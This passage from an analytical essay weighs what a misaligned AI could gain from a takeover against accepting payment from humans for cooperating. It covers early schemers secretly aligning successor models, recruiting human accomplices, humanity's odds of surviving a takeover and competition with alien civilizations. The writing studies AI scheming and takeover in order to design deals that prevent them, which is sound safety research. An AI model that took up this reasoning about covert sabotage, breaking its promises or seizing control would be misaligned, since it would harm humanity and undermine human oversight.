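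The early schemer could also hope for a trade, in which the successor rewards it for its help. The successor would have to be misaligned, win, and believe it was rational to reward help it had never agreed to reward. Redwood Research compares the early schemer to someone who betrays a besieged city in the hope that the conquering army will be grateful, and notes that such traitors have had mixed results. *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* explains that the successor might not reward the early AI because, by the time it could do so, the early AI would already have made its choice, and nothing the successor did could change it.

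A more exotic version of trading does not depend on the successor's gratitude. The early schemer might reason that early schemers elsewhere in a very large universe face the same decision and reason as it does, so its choice is evidence about theirs. If each helped whichever misaligned AI succeeded it, each might gain from the others' help. Redwood Research notes that this requires the AI to accept some controversial philosophy.

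The last route is for the early schemer to align the successor with itself. Its opportunities depend on its job, which could range from scoring the successor's answers during training to running the entire training process. Redwood Research doubts that this would generally work. The company that built the early schemer failed to align it, and the early schemer would have to do better in secret and with less feedback. It also may not know its own goals well enough to pass them on. It could instead try to make the successor loyal to it and leave the details until later, but that might also be hard to do unnoticed.

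A linear AI can combine these routes into one estimate of what a successor's takeover is worth to it. The simplest way is to count any successor's takeover as a success and put all the doubt about the successor's goals into s, the captured share. An early schemer that accepted the 25% figure for convergence and expected nothing from the other routes would set s at 0.25.

### When a payment beats helping the successor

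*Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* turns this choice into an inequality. Let h be the probability that humans stay in control if the early AI works against them, and let d be the amount by which its cooperation would raise that probability. The AI should cooperate if

(value of the payment) × h > (value of an AI takeover − value of the payment) × d

The left side is what the AI gains from being compensated for cooperating in cases where humans would have won anyway. The right side is what it loses in cases where its cooperation prevents a takeover it would have preferred to the compensation.

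The same result follows from comparing the two options directly. For a linear AI with trust q:

- cooperating is worth qx(h + d) + s(1 − h − d)
- working against humans is worth s(1 − h)

Cooperation is better when qx(h + d) > sd, so the offer x must exceed sd/(q(h + d)). If humans are certain to stay in control when the AI cooperates, then h + d = 1 and d equals p, the probability that the takeover succeeds. The offer must then exceed ps/q, as in the simple rule for an AI that attempts the takeover itself.

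An early schemer usually has much less influence than that. In the earlier example, the AI's help raised humans' chance of keeping control from 60% to 61%, so h = 0.6 and d = 0.01. With full trust, the offer must exceed about 1.6% of the endowment if the successor shares all of the AI's goals (s = 1). If s = 0.25, the figure is 0.01 × 0.25/0.61, or about 0.4%. The offer can be small even at s = 1 because cooperating only lowers the successor's chance of winning from 40% to 39%, and the AI would value that victory just as much as if it had helped.

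A reward that depends on the AI's help is different, because the AI loses it completely by cooperating with humans. The proposal adds a term for this. If a victorious successor would pay the early AI y for its help, on top of whatever the victory is already worth to it, the condition becomes

qx(h + d) > sd + y(1 − h)

Suppose the early AI expects such a reward to be worth 0.5% of the endowment on average. This adds 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.002 to the right side, almost as much as the 0.0025 from a 25% chance of shared goals, and raises the required offer from about 0.4% to 0.7%. Trading with a successor could therefore matter a great deal even if the reward were small, but only if the early AI had some reason to expect the reward.

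The value of d also depends on how the AI thinks about its copies. One copy among thousands might make almost no difference by its own actions. But a copy that treats its choice as evidence of what all the others will choose may count their combined effect, which could be large. For this reason, the proposal includes making different AIs' decisions less correlated and avoiding, for certain AIs, decision theories that take such correlations into account.

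It also suggests a way for humans to lower d. They could tell the AI that, if they win, they will later simulate it many times facing this same decision and reward the simulations that cooperate. If the AI expects 99 simulations and can't tell them from the real situation, it should think there is only a 1% chance that its choice affects who wins. The effective value of d then falls to a hundredth of its original value. Misaligned AIs could also run simulations after a victory, so the humans' offer might only match a similar incentive from them.

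### Making each generation want something different

*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* also proposes reducing s itself, by making it less likely that one generation of AIs shares the next generation's goals. Developers would still try to align every generation with humans, but between generations they would vary parts of the training that may affect the goals an AI forms early on, such as the random starting weights, the network design or the order of the data. If two generations still turned out misaligned, they would probably want different things.

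In the example above, reducing the chance of shared goals from 25% to 5% would lower the required offer from about 0.4% of the endowment to less than 0.1%. The proposal works only against an AI that plans to behave well and let a later generation take over. It does not work against an AI that can take over by itself or one that expects to make its successor loyal.

The proposal might also fail to change the goals. Its example is a personal assistant, which may come to want to help its user however developers train it, because the job rewards helping. If misaligned goals also come from the task, changing the starting point or the order of the data won't give successive generations different goals. Developers would have to change the task, which could make the model less useful. The proposal is more likely to work if early training data has a lasting effect on an AI's goals. Even then, the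 early AI has to believe that its successor will want something else, so developers would need to show it convincing evidence of how the training had changed.

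## What humans would keep after a takeover

Humans may keep part of the reachable universe after an AI takeover, which would leave less for the AIs to divide. If humans keep a fraction H and one AI gets a fraction r of the remainder, that AI's captured share is s = r(1 − H).

After a takeover, humanity could be extinct. It could also hold a protected domain, such as Earth or the solar system, in a universe that AIs otherwise control, or a large territory under a negotiated partition. Or humans could keep their property in an economy that AIs dominate. The table shows what each outcome means for one of five equal AIs that divide whatever humans don't hold. The holdings in the last two rows are only illustrations.

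| Outcome | Human holding (H) | One AI's captured share (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 20% |
| Protected solar system | at most 10⁻²¹ | 20% |
| Negotiated partition | 10% | 18% |
| AI-dominated economy with human property | 2% | 19.6% |

### The price of sparing Earth

The figure in the second row is the solar system's one star divided by the endowment's total of at least 10²¹ stars. Earth has about 1/330,000 of the Sun's mass, so Earth alone is a few parts in 10²⁷ of the endowment.

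Keeping humans alive would reduce an AI's resources more through delay than through the matter humans used. An AI that industrialised as fast as it could would ruin the human habitat, so preserving that habitat would slow it down. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that keeping humans physically alive would delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. This is consistent with Ord's estimate in *The precipice* (2020) that each year of delay forfeits about one part in five billion.

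An AI would give up more by sparing the whole solar system than by sparing only Earth, at least early on. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years. An AI that left the Sun alone would have to start with planets and asteroids, or travel to another star for fuel. If that delayed it by 20 years, it would lose four parts in a billion. It could also surround the Sun with energy collectors and leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, giving up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output.

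Whether humans would survive a takeover greatly affects what they would offer to prevent one, but it has almost no effect on what the AI would accept to cooperate. A linear AI that expects to rule alone, has a 50% chance of success and fully trusts humans would require more than 50% of the endowment. If it also expects to give up a billionth of its winnings to keep humans alive, it would require more than 49.99999995%.

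The first exception is an AI that cares mostly about the next few years, which could lose a noticeable part of what it values by waiting a month. Greenblatt notes that such an AI would also have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal. The second exception is a race between AIs. If one of five competing AIs pauses for a month, its rivals could permanently take some of the territory it would have held. If it lost a tenth of its fifth of the endowment this way, it would lose 2% of the whole, but if all five paused for the month, each would lose almost nothing.

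### Would an AI pay even that much?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for decades, accepts that sparing Earth would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources. He calculates that Earth receives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, and compares asking an AI to leave us that light to asking Bernard Arnault, who has a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault can easily afford it, but that doesn't mean he will send the money. An AI with no interest in humans would gain nothing by sparing Earth, so even a tiny loss of resources would be a reason not to.

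Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that humans could earn their sunlight by trading. Comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but not that the stronger one gains more by trading than by taking the other's land. Humans would have to produce more of what the AI wants with Earth's sunlight than the AI could produce with it, which is unlikely.

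Finnveden is more hopeful, though he also starts from the premise that the solar system is a negligible part of what an expanding AI could reach. He thinks even a slight concern for humans might be enough for the AI to leave them a small utopia, and he would like developers to make that concern more likely in case their attempts at full alignment fail. His argument requires an AI with some concern for humans, however weak, while Yudkowsky's applies to an AI with none, so they could both be right.

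In *But why would the AI kill us?*, alignment researcher Nate Soares is pessimistic that a misaligned AI would have even a weak motive to spare humans. He thinks that getting an AI to care about humans even a tiny bit, in a way that survives its becoming far more capable and reflecting on its goals, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He adds that the AI would have a practical reason to kill humans, because people who have built one superintelligence could build another.

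Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, estimates that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and he points out that people spend far more than that on all sorts of goals, including following the wishes of gods they doubt exist. He thinks preferences form messily, so an AI could easily end up caring slightly about the civilization that made it. Carl Shulman argues that an AI could stop surviving humans from building a rival superintelligence by assigning several AI police officers to each of them. He thinks the police would need little energy compared with the humans themselves, and far less than a trillionth of the total.

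A weak motive to spare Earth could also come from outside the AI. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* proposes that humans who succeed at alignment should later simulate AIs that have just taken over and reward the ones that spare Earth. An AI that has actually taken over might then spare Earth in case it is in such a simulation.

Greenblatt turns these considerations into rough probabilities, all conditional on a takeover. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and about a 20% chance that a small motive would fail, for example because the AIs are racing or never get round to acting on it. Together these give roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. After allowing for stronger motives, which would improve the odds a little, and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly,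 he estimates about a 15% chance that industrial expansion causes extinction.

Deliberate killing adds to the risk. Greenblatt estimates a 4% chance that AIs cause extinction because they actively want people dead or changed beyond recognition. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he gives a 5% chance that the takeover itself does, since weaker AIs might need to kill many people to win. Overall, he estimates about a 25% chance of extinction and expects about half of all people to die on average. A reader who accepted the structure of the argument put the chance that an AI cares about people even a little at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction much more likely.

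These are guesses about minds that don't exist, and they differ widely, but the differences hardly affect s. If sparing humans takes a billionth of the AI's resources, its expected loss is 0.75 billionths at Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction and 0.1 billionths at a 90% chance.

Humans in a protected domain would have no bargaining power and would depend on the AI's goodwill or on its beliefs about simulations. The arrangement could still last a very long time, because the AI would gain almost nothing by ending it, and an AI that can preserve its goals exactly can also preserve a weak concern for humans. But the humans might not keep Earth. Greenblatt notes that an AI with a very weak motive might destroy the biosphere and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them on computers, using perhaps a trillionth of its resources.

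### When a takeover stops halfway

Humans could keep far more if the AI never gains complete control. According to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on AIs being able to take over very easily and in many ways. A weaker AI might seize some data centres, factories and weapons while humans and the AIs loyal to them hold the rest. Each side could then seriously damage the other, so they might agree to divide the future between them.

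Suppose the AI has a 90% chance of winning a war for the whole reachable universe, and the war would set the winner back 50 years. By Ord's estimate, that delay would lose only about one part in a hundred million of the reachable universe. Avoiding the war therefore saves almost nothing, so a Nash bargain would give humans a share almost exactly equal to their 10% chance of winning. If there is also a 20% chance that the war destroys both sides, the AI's expected share from fighting falls to 72% (0.8 × 0.9) and humanity's to 8% (0.8 × 0.1). The bargain would split the remaining 20% equally, giving the AI 82% and humans 18%.

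The 10% that humans keep in the first case does not make the takeover less attractive to a linear AI. Fighting gives the AI a 90% chance of the whole endowment (p = 0.9, s = 1), and settling gives it 90% of the endowment for certain (p = 1, s = 0.9), so both are worth 0.9 of the endowment. Multiplying the two 90% figures would count the same human resistance twice. What humans keep reduces the value of the attempt only when it is in addition to their chance of defeating the AI, for instance because the AI chooses to give it to them.

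### Barnett's case for settlement

Matthew Barnett, of the AI startup Mechanize, thinks that powerful AIs would usually prefer compromise to conquest, even if their values differed from ours. War destroys resources, and whoever starts one might lose. He argues that AIs would gain little from defeating humans who were too weak to threaten them. An AI with valuable skills could instead sell its labour, grow rich and buy what it wanted. Humans would live on their investments and pensions, much as retired people do today.

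Barnett expects the AIs to respect human property out of self-interest. They would need stable laws to deal with one another, and because each generation of AIs will become obsolete in turn, a law that let them rob humans might later let newer AIs rob them. He also doubts that one AI or one united group would ever hold nearly all the power, since wealth and military strength have seldom been that concentrated. He has put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10%.

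Barnett's argument that AIs would want to avoid the losses of war is weak when the prize is this large. An AI that was sure to win would give humans at most what it would lose by fighting. A 50-year war would lose it one part in a hundred million of the reachable universe, or about 200 galaxies. In one discussion, Barnett described a future in which AIs own 99.99% of the universe and humans, with 0.01%, are still vastly richer than today. That 0.01% is two million galaxies, ten thousand times what the AI would give up to avoid the war. Humans could keep that much only if the AIs had some other reason to respect their property.

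The argument from law is better, but it depends on the AIs being unable to separate human property from their own. AIs could protect each other's property but not humans', much as rival colonial powers made deals with each other and left out the local tribe. Barnett replies that AIs and humans won't divide into two clear groups, because people and AIs with many different interests will share the same institutions. This seems plausible early on, when humans still own most of the capital and run the courts, but it is harder to rely on once the AIs run the courts too.

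The transition could also be too fast for a peaceful settlement. An AI with a temporary advantage might have to use it before humans align a stronger system, and existing institutions can't easily hand over much of their power within a few years. If AIs without political rights came to own 95% of all capital, human governments might tax it away, which would give the AIs a reason to seize power first. Barnett would address this by giving AIs legal rights early.

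Even if human property survives, its share of the total could shrink. Suppose humans start with half of all wealth, and AI wealth grows by 25% a year while human wealth grows by 20% because humans spend more of their income. After a century, humans would own about 1.7% of the total. If they reinvested enough to match the AIs' growth, they would still own half. The human share would depend on how much humans save, whether their investments keep up, and whether the AIs obey the law.

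An economy like this could arise without a takeover. Greenblatt doesn't count it as a takeover if AIs gain their power through deals that they largely keep. An AI that expects to earn 15% of the endowment lawfully in such an economy has no reason to attempt a takeover worth 10%, even if nobody offers to pay it to stay peaceful. But it might earn far less, because developers who can train or copy competing AIs would push its wages down towards the cost of running it.

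### Why a large human territory might not last

A partition reflects each side's strength when they agree to it, and the balance of strength may change quickly. Suppose humans receive 40% of the endowment because they have a 40% chance of winning a war. Ten years later the AI has better weapons and more factories, and humanity's chance has fallen to 1%. By breaking the agreement, the AI can now expect to gain about 39% of the endowment. If humans foresee this, they may prefer to fight while their chance is still 40%.

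Political scientists call this a commitment problem. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard bargaining model of war to AIs with broadly human capabilities and argues that these problems are especially likely between AIs and humans. It argues that information failures are also especially likely, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. If humans can't tell whether the AI's chance of victory is 60% or 95%, they may demand more than it will concede.

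To keep a large territory, humans would need bargaining power that doesn't fade. They might keep weapons that would automatically destroy valuable equipment if the AI attacked, but these would matter less as the AI spread to other stars. AIs loyal to humans could help more than weapons if they expanded as fast as the misaligned AI. Both sides might also have a system that neither could alter enforce an agreement between them, provided humans could check what they were agreeing to.

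Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years, groups of galaxies will be too far apart to have any contact with each other. Humans who still held their own groups by then would be safe from attack by the AI, but their agreement with it would have to last that long.

### Paying human accomplices

Some humans might help the AI win and expect a reward. The podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023) describes one route to takeover in which an AI offers technology and other advantages to countries that collaborate. Most such rewards would take a negligible share of the reachable universe, since giving a ruler better weapons, a longer life or control of a continent would require far less than one galaxy.

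An ambitious accomplice could demand a fraction of the endowment. Suppose the AI has a 20% chance of success alone and a 30% chance with the accomplice's help, and would keep everything if it succeeded without promising a share. If it promises the accomplice a fraction h and intends to keep the promise, its expected share is 0.3(1 − h). This is more than the 0.2 it could expect alone as long as h is below one third, so the accomplice could demand at most a third. Competition between possible accomplices would lower that figure, as it does for interchangeable AI allies.

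A human accomplice has almost all of their bargaining power before the AI wins. According to Redwood Research's notes, an AI might kill fewer people to keep human allies "for some transitional period". After that, the AI has no use for them, and they can't force it to keep its promises. A careful accomplice would ask for their reward in advance, which in practice means money, weapons or technology rather than galaxies. Someone with access to the AI's training could instead try to make the AI loyal to them, so that it would still want to reward them after it had won.

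A promise that the AI doesn't intend to keep does not reduce s. If the AI in the example promises a third of the endowment but thinks there is only a 10% chance that it will keep the promise, it expects to lose about 3% of the endowment to its accomplice after winning, so s is about 0.97. An equally sceptical accomplice would also value the promise at about 3% of the endowment, and might want something more reliable before helping.

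## Losses to alien civilizations

A victorious AI would compete with rival AIs and surviving humans from the start, but alien civilizations, if there are any, may have begun expanding long before it. An AI that left Earth to claim 20 billion galaxies could find aliens already living in most of them. Estimates of what would be left for it range from well under 1% of the cosmic endowment to nearly all of it. Much of the disagreement is about what observers can infer from their own existence.

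### Arriving second

Suppose a civilization 2 billion light years away began expanding 1 billion years ago at 80% of the speed of light. Its frontier has covered 0.8 billion light years, leaving a gap of 1.2 billion. If an AI leaves Earth today at the same speed, the two frontiers meet in the middle of the gap, 0.6 billion light years from Earth, in 750 million years (ignoring the expansion of space). The AI gets 30% of the line between the two starting points. Nobody on Earth could know about this expansion yet, because light from its start has travelled only half the distance here.

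Light from an expanding civilization would arrive before its frontier, but not by much if the frontier is fast. A civilization expanding at 90% of light speed holds 73% (0.9³) of the volume its light has reached, compared with 12.5% for one expanding at half of light speed. So most places that a fast civilization's light has reached are already inside it, and observers still outside will probably see no sign of it. Seeing no aliens is therefore good evidence against slow civilizations but only weak evidence against fast ones.

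### The grabby aliens model

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) presents a simple model of "grabby" alien civilizations, which expand at a steady speed, visibly change the space they hold, and keep it unless another grabby civilization displaces them. No new civilization like ours can arise in that space. The model's three parameters are how steeply the chance of a grabby civilization appearing rises with time, how often such civilizations appear, and how fast they expand.

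The first parameter comes from the idea that life must complete several hard steps, each of which would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing one step is roughly proportional to the time available, so the chance of completing n steps is roughly proportional to that time raised to the power n. With six hard steps, doubling the time makes success about 64 times as likely.

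Earth's history gives a rough value for n. On a planet that completes all n hard steps, the steps divide the habitable period into n + 1 intervals of equal average length, including the time left after the last step. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain. Dividing 5.4 by 1.1 and subtracting one gives 3.9 steps. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, and the same calculation with that interval gives 12.5. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle estimate and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.

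"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates how often grabby civilizations appear by treating humanity's present date as a random draw from the dates at which such civilizations begin. The paper argues that this is reasonable because humanity might become grabby within about ten million years and nothing suggests that our place and time are unusual. The date counts as evidence even if humanity never expands. The paper estimates how fast grabby civilizations expand from the fact that we see none in the sky. In its simulations, speeds below about a third of light speed make an empty sky very unlikely, and it concludes that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

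The reason to believe in grabby aliens is that humanity seems to have appeared early. About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand. If planets around those stars can support advanced life, the power law implies that, with six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing it. Over 99% of advanced life should then appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Grabby aliens would explain why we appeared so early. Once they have filled the universe, no other civilization can appear in an empty part of it, so any civilization that sees an empty sky must have appeared early.

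With these fits, grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe. An expansion from Earth would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, and each civilization would end up with 100,000 to 30 million galaxies.

### From galaxies to a share

Dividing those territories by Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies gives a captured share of 0.0005% to 0.15%. An estimate based on the distance to the nearest aliens falls within that range. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, describes earlier models by the physicist S. Jay Olson in which the nearest expanding civilizations are about a billion light years away. If aliens that far off stopped an AI halfway in every direction, it would hold a sphere with a radius of 0.5 billion light years. The endowment's radius is 16.5 billion light years, so the AI's share would be (0.5/16.5)³,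 or about 0.003%.

The division assumes, among other things, that both sources mean the same thing by a galaxy. Hanson and colleagues include small galaxies with far fewer stars than the Milky Way. At their density, the endowment would contain about 38 billion galaxies, which would roughly halve the shares. The division also assumes that the AI could travel at nearly the speed of light. At half that speed, the endowment would shrink to an eighth, or 2.5 billion galaxies, and a territory of 30 million would be 1.2% of it. That share is an upper limit, because slower expansion also makes the territories smaller.

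The calculation also treats Earth as a typical starting point, although the earliest civilizations usually get the largest territories. It assumes that civilizations stop expanding where they meet and keep the territory they hold. The resulting share covers everything launched from Earth, so the AI would still have to divide it with any partners.

### Perhaps there is nobody else

The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the huge number of stars and the absence of any sign of alien life. People often estimate the number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate of star formation and the fraction of habitable planets on which life appears. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that the paradox results from using a single best guess for each factor.

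"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example in which the chance of intelligent life at each star is the product of nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for each factor gives a chance of one in a billion, or about 100 civilizations among the galaxy's 100 billion stars. An empty galaxy would then be almost impossible. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few small factors can make the whole product tiny.

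Sandberg and colleagues collected published values for each factor and recombined them at random, which gave a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. They think even this understates the uncertainty, because nobody knows how easily life starts. They argue that reasonable estimates of the fraction of suitable planets where it does could span 200 orders of magnitude. A popular summary of the paper, also called *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, adds that the lack of any sign of aliens shifts estimates towards life being rare, and shifts the most uncertain ones the most.

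If nobody else exists in the observable universe, almost the whole endowment is unclaimed. The region that an expansion from Earth could affect is only about 4.5% of the observable universe by volume, and a civilization starting today from outside the observable universe would be too far away to reach it. An AI could then lose territory only to civilizations that have yet to appear. So it matters whether 10% is too low or too high, which depends on what we can infer from our own existence.

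### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Anyone who asks how easily life and intelligence appear must live somewhere they appeared, however rare they are. Their appearance on Earth therefore doesn't by itself show that they appear easily. Philosophers have proposed two main rules for reasoning in this situation.

Under the self-sampling assumption, observers reason as if they were picked at random from all actual observers, or from some relevant group of them. If the universe is so large that somebody like us would exist anyway, our existence doesn't favour common life over rare life. Under the self-indication assumption, observers reason as if they were picked from all the observers who might have existed. If one theory implies a thousand times as many observers like us as a rival does, its odds relative to that rival increase by a factor of a thousand.

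Without other evidence, the self-indication assumption would lead us to expect aliens to be as common as possible. The empty sky limits how common they can be, because if expanding aliens were too common, they would have taken Earth long ago. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping 2026) gives a formula that combines these two effects. Let m be the average number of alien expansions that would have reached any given galaxy by now. A galaxy is still unclaimed with probability e⁻ᵐ. If the number of civilizations like ours is proportional to the number of expanding ones, the number in unclaimed galaxies is proportional to m × e⁻ᵐ.

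The table compares three values of m that an observer considered equally likely at first. It assumes that the universe is large enough for a few free galaxies to remain even in the last row.

| Average number of arrivals (m) | Galaxies already taken | Probability under self-indication | Probability under self-sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 33% |
| 1 | 63% | 99.6% | 33% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.1% | 33% |

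Self-indication puts almost all the probability on the middle row, where aliens are nearly as common as they can be without having overrun most observers like us. In that row, aliens already hold most of the universe and will take much of the rest before an AI leaving Earth can reach it. Self-sampling, used in this simple way, does not change the probability of the first row, where aliens have hardly begun to spread.

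### The share under self-indication

Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, simulated civilizations spreading at 80% of light speed, using a version of the Fermi paper's uncertainty estimates adjusted for the lack of visible aliens and for the self-indication assumption. In the simulations, aliens had on average colonised 95% of the reachable universe by the time probes from Earth arrived, leaving an expected share of 5% for an expansion from Earth.

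At Finnveden's median estimate of how often planets produce expanding civilizations, Earth gets only 0.5% of the reachable universe. The average is 5%, because such civilizations might be rarer than that, in which case Earth gets much more. The average is the relevant figure for an AI whose utility is linear in resources. Finnveden also found that if nothing had left Earth, aliens would eventually have taken about two thirds of this 5%.

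An AI might reach the same practical conclusion while rejecting self-indication. Suppose it wants paperclips anywhere in a very large universe and regards its choice as settling what all its exact copies on other planets will do. If civilizations are common, it has more copies, and its choice affects more paperclips. So the AI should give that possibility more weight when deciding, even if it doesn't consider that possibility more probable. According to Finnveden, for goals that simply add up value across the universe, this method always leads to the same actions as self-indication.

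A commenter on his essay described an exception. Suppose one theory says that only planets exactly like Earth have life, but always have it, and another says that every planet has a 50% chance of life. Self-indication favours the first by two to one, because it makes Earth's inhabitants twice as likely to exist. An agent that also counts others who reason as it does, wherever they evolved, should give the second much more weight. The argument from copies gives an AI with a purely self-regarding goal no reason to act as if aliens were common.

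### Cook's replication

Tristan Cook rebuilt the grabby aliens model in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* and applied both rules to it. He added uncertainty about how difficult the steps are, which planets can support life, and what fraction of civilizations expand. Under self-indication, the probability that humanity is alone in the observable universe was below 0.1% for all three of his starting estimates.

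The case that best fitted the evidence has about 7,000 grabby civilizations per volume the size of the observable universe. A grabby civilization from Earth would then get about 0.1% of the region it could otherwise reach. This share is within the range from Hanson's model, and it is compatible with Finnveden's average of 5% because that average also includes less crowded cases.

Self-sampling gave the opposite result. When Cook compared humanity with all intelligent civilizations that hadn't yet expanded, his middle starting estimate of how easily life arises gave an 85% probability that we are alone. The probability was 64% when he started by assuming life arises more easily and 92% when he started by assuming it arises less easily. This is surprising because the original model also uses a form of self-sampling, yet it predicts that aliens are nearby.

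According to Cook, the original model switches between two comparison groups. Hanson's team estimated the number of hard steps by, in effect, comparing humanity with observers on planets that stay habitable for about as long as Earth. Humanity isn't particularly early in that group, because star formation is declining and all such observers will appear within about 50 billion years. But the team argued that humanity is early by comparing it with all advanced civilizations, including those on planets that stay habitable far longer. In this larger group, humanity's early arrival is evidence that there are few hard steps or that long-lived planets can't support advanced life. Either conclusion makes that arrival less surprising, so there is less need to invoke aliens to explain it.

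The likelihood of nearby aliens therefore depends heavily on whether advanced life can arise on planets around small, long-lived stars. If astronomers learned that it can, our early arrival would be puzzling again and self-sampling would favour nearby aliens. This shift might be gradual. When Cook used very broad starting estimates and assumed that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years, the probability of being alone fell to 59%. It fell to 40% if the only evidence was that we are not inside alien territory, rather than that we see no such territory.

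### Newer models and quieter aliens

Kipping notes that Mills and colleagues forcefully challenged the hard steps in 2025, and he built a model without them. In this model, each galaxy has the same small chance per year of starting an expansion, once enough time has passed for planets to form and life to evolve. He found that expansions at nearly light speed would have filled half the universe by now if one galaxy in a billion had ever started one. At a tenth of light speed, filling half the universe by now would take one galaxy in a million.

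Kipping's model shows how strongly the size of each territory depends on when civilizations appear, but it can't give a share by itself because it doesn't estimate how many expansions there have been. If one galaxy in a billion has started an expansion and half of all galaxies are taken, each expansion holds at least 500 million galaxies on average. At the density of galaxies Kipping uses, that is about 9% of the endowment, compared with at most 0.15% in Hanson's model. The shares differ because Hanson's model assumes many hard steps, which make civilizations appear close together in time and leave each with a small territory, while Kipping's assumes a constant rate, which lets the first few take enormous territories before the next ones start. An AI leaving Earth now would be one of the later starters, so it should expect less than the average.

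These estimates all use the empty sky as evidence, which is a mistake if aliens are hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without obvious signs, and that astronomers have ruled out only conspicuous expansion. One survey of about 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight. The survey covered a tiny fraction of the galaxies an AI might want, and it could have missed a civilization using 10% of the starlight.

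Hanson and colleagues accept that alien territory might look only slightly different from empty space. In that case we can't infer from the sky that aliens expand fast, and astronomers might find long circular arcs at the borders of alien territory. Aliens this hard to see could be much closer than the models suggest and could take more of what an AI hoped to claim. It is less clear, though, that they would fill their territory completely. If they left most of the matter alone, an AI might be able to use it with their permission.

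### What an AI should expect

These arguments lead to very different expected shares. The table assumes that an AI gets the whole endowment if there are no other expanding civilizations. It uses Cook's middle estimate for self-sampling and Finnveden's 5% for cases where aliens exist.

| View | Chance of no aliens | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's model, taken as certain | 0% | at most 0.15% |
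| Self-indication, using Finnveden's average | close to 0% | 5% |
| Self-sampling, using Cook's middle estimate | 85% | 86% |

The last figure is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.05, or about 86%. Replacing the 5% with 0.1% would lower it only to 85%, so under self-sampling the result depends far more on the chance of being alone than on how crowded the universe is if aliens exist. Cook's other two starting estimates of that chance, 64% and 92%, would give about 66% and 92%.

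An AI might be unsure which rule is right. If it gave self-indication and self-sampling equal weight, its expected share would be about 45%. With only 10% confidence in self-sampling, it would still expect about 13%, mostly from the possibility that there is nobody else. A linear AI should therefore expect a very small share only if it is nearly certain that aliens are common. There is no agreed way to choose between the rules, and a capable AI might settle on one of them or find a better one.

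Self-indication would also reduce how much the AI could expect to hold. It favours theories on which civilizations like ours are common but few of them ever expand, since expanding civilizations leave less room for observers like us. In Cook's best-fitting case, only 2.5% of them expand. An AI that accepted this reasoning should suspect that something would stop its own expansion. But whatever stopped the AI might stop humans as well, and alien settlers would take galaxies from whoever left Earth, so these losses can shrink the payment as well as what the AI would gain from a takeover.

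### Trade and merger at the border

An AI that met aliens could try to recover some of its loss by trading with them. Cook includes a simple model in which a civilization spends some of its resources on what another one wants and gets something it values in return. Under one assumption about how good the available trades are, it can trade profitably with 37% of the territory that others hold, and can get back twice the value of what it spends with 14%. Under a more generous assumption, the figures are 90% and 82%. Cook chose these assumptions to illustrate the effect, and nobody has any evidence of what aliens would want.

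The gain also depends on how much the AI has to offer. Take the earlier example of an AI that gets 80% of its value from energy and 20% from raw matter, and suppose its alien neighbours have the opposite preferences. With 5% of each resource, its share is 5%. If it traded all its matter for an equal fraction of the total energy, it would have 10% of the energy and its share would rise to 8%. The two sides needn't ship anything between galaxies, since each could use some of its own territory for the other's purposes.

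Distance would limit trade further, because the two sides have to exchange messages to agree on terms. An AI could trade more easily with aliens near its border than with those on the far side of the endowment. It would also have to trust its trading partners to keep their promises in places it couldn't inspect for millions of years.

If the AI and its alien neighbours built a joint successor, as allied AIs might after a takeover, such trades could be easier to enforce and the two sides could avoid a war at their border. An AI with 5% of the territory wouldn't get an equal say in the successor, because its neighbours could refuse to merge and keep their 95%. If both sides had linear goals, wanted the same matter and didn't expect a war, the AI would still get about 5%.

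The AI would lose less if some aliens shared its goals, because they would use their galaxies for those goals too. But they would do that whether or not the AI took over Earth, so their existence gives it no extra reason to attempt a takeover. It could even give the AI less reason, because these aliens might otherwise have taken some of the galaxies that the AI would seize.

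## Losses from delay and conflict

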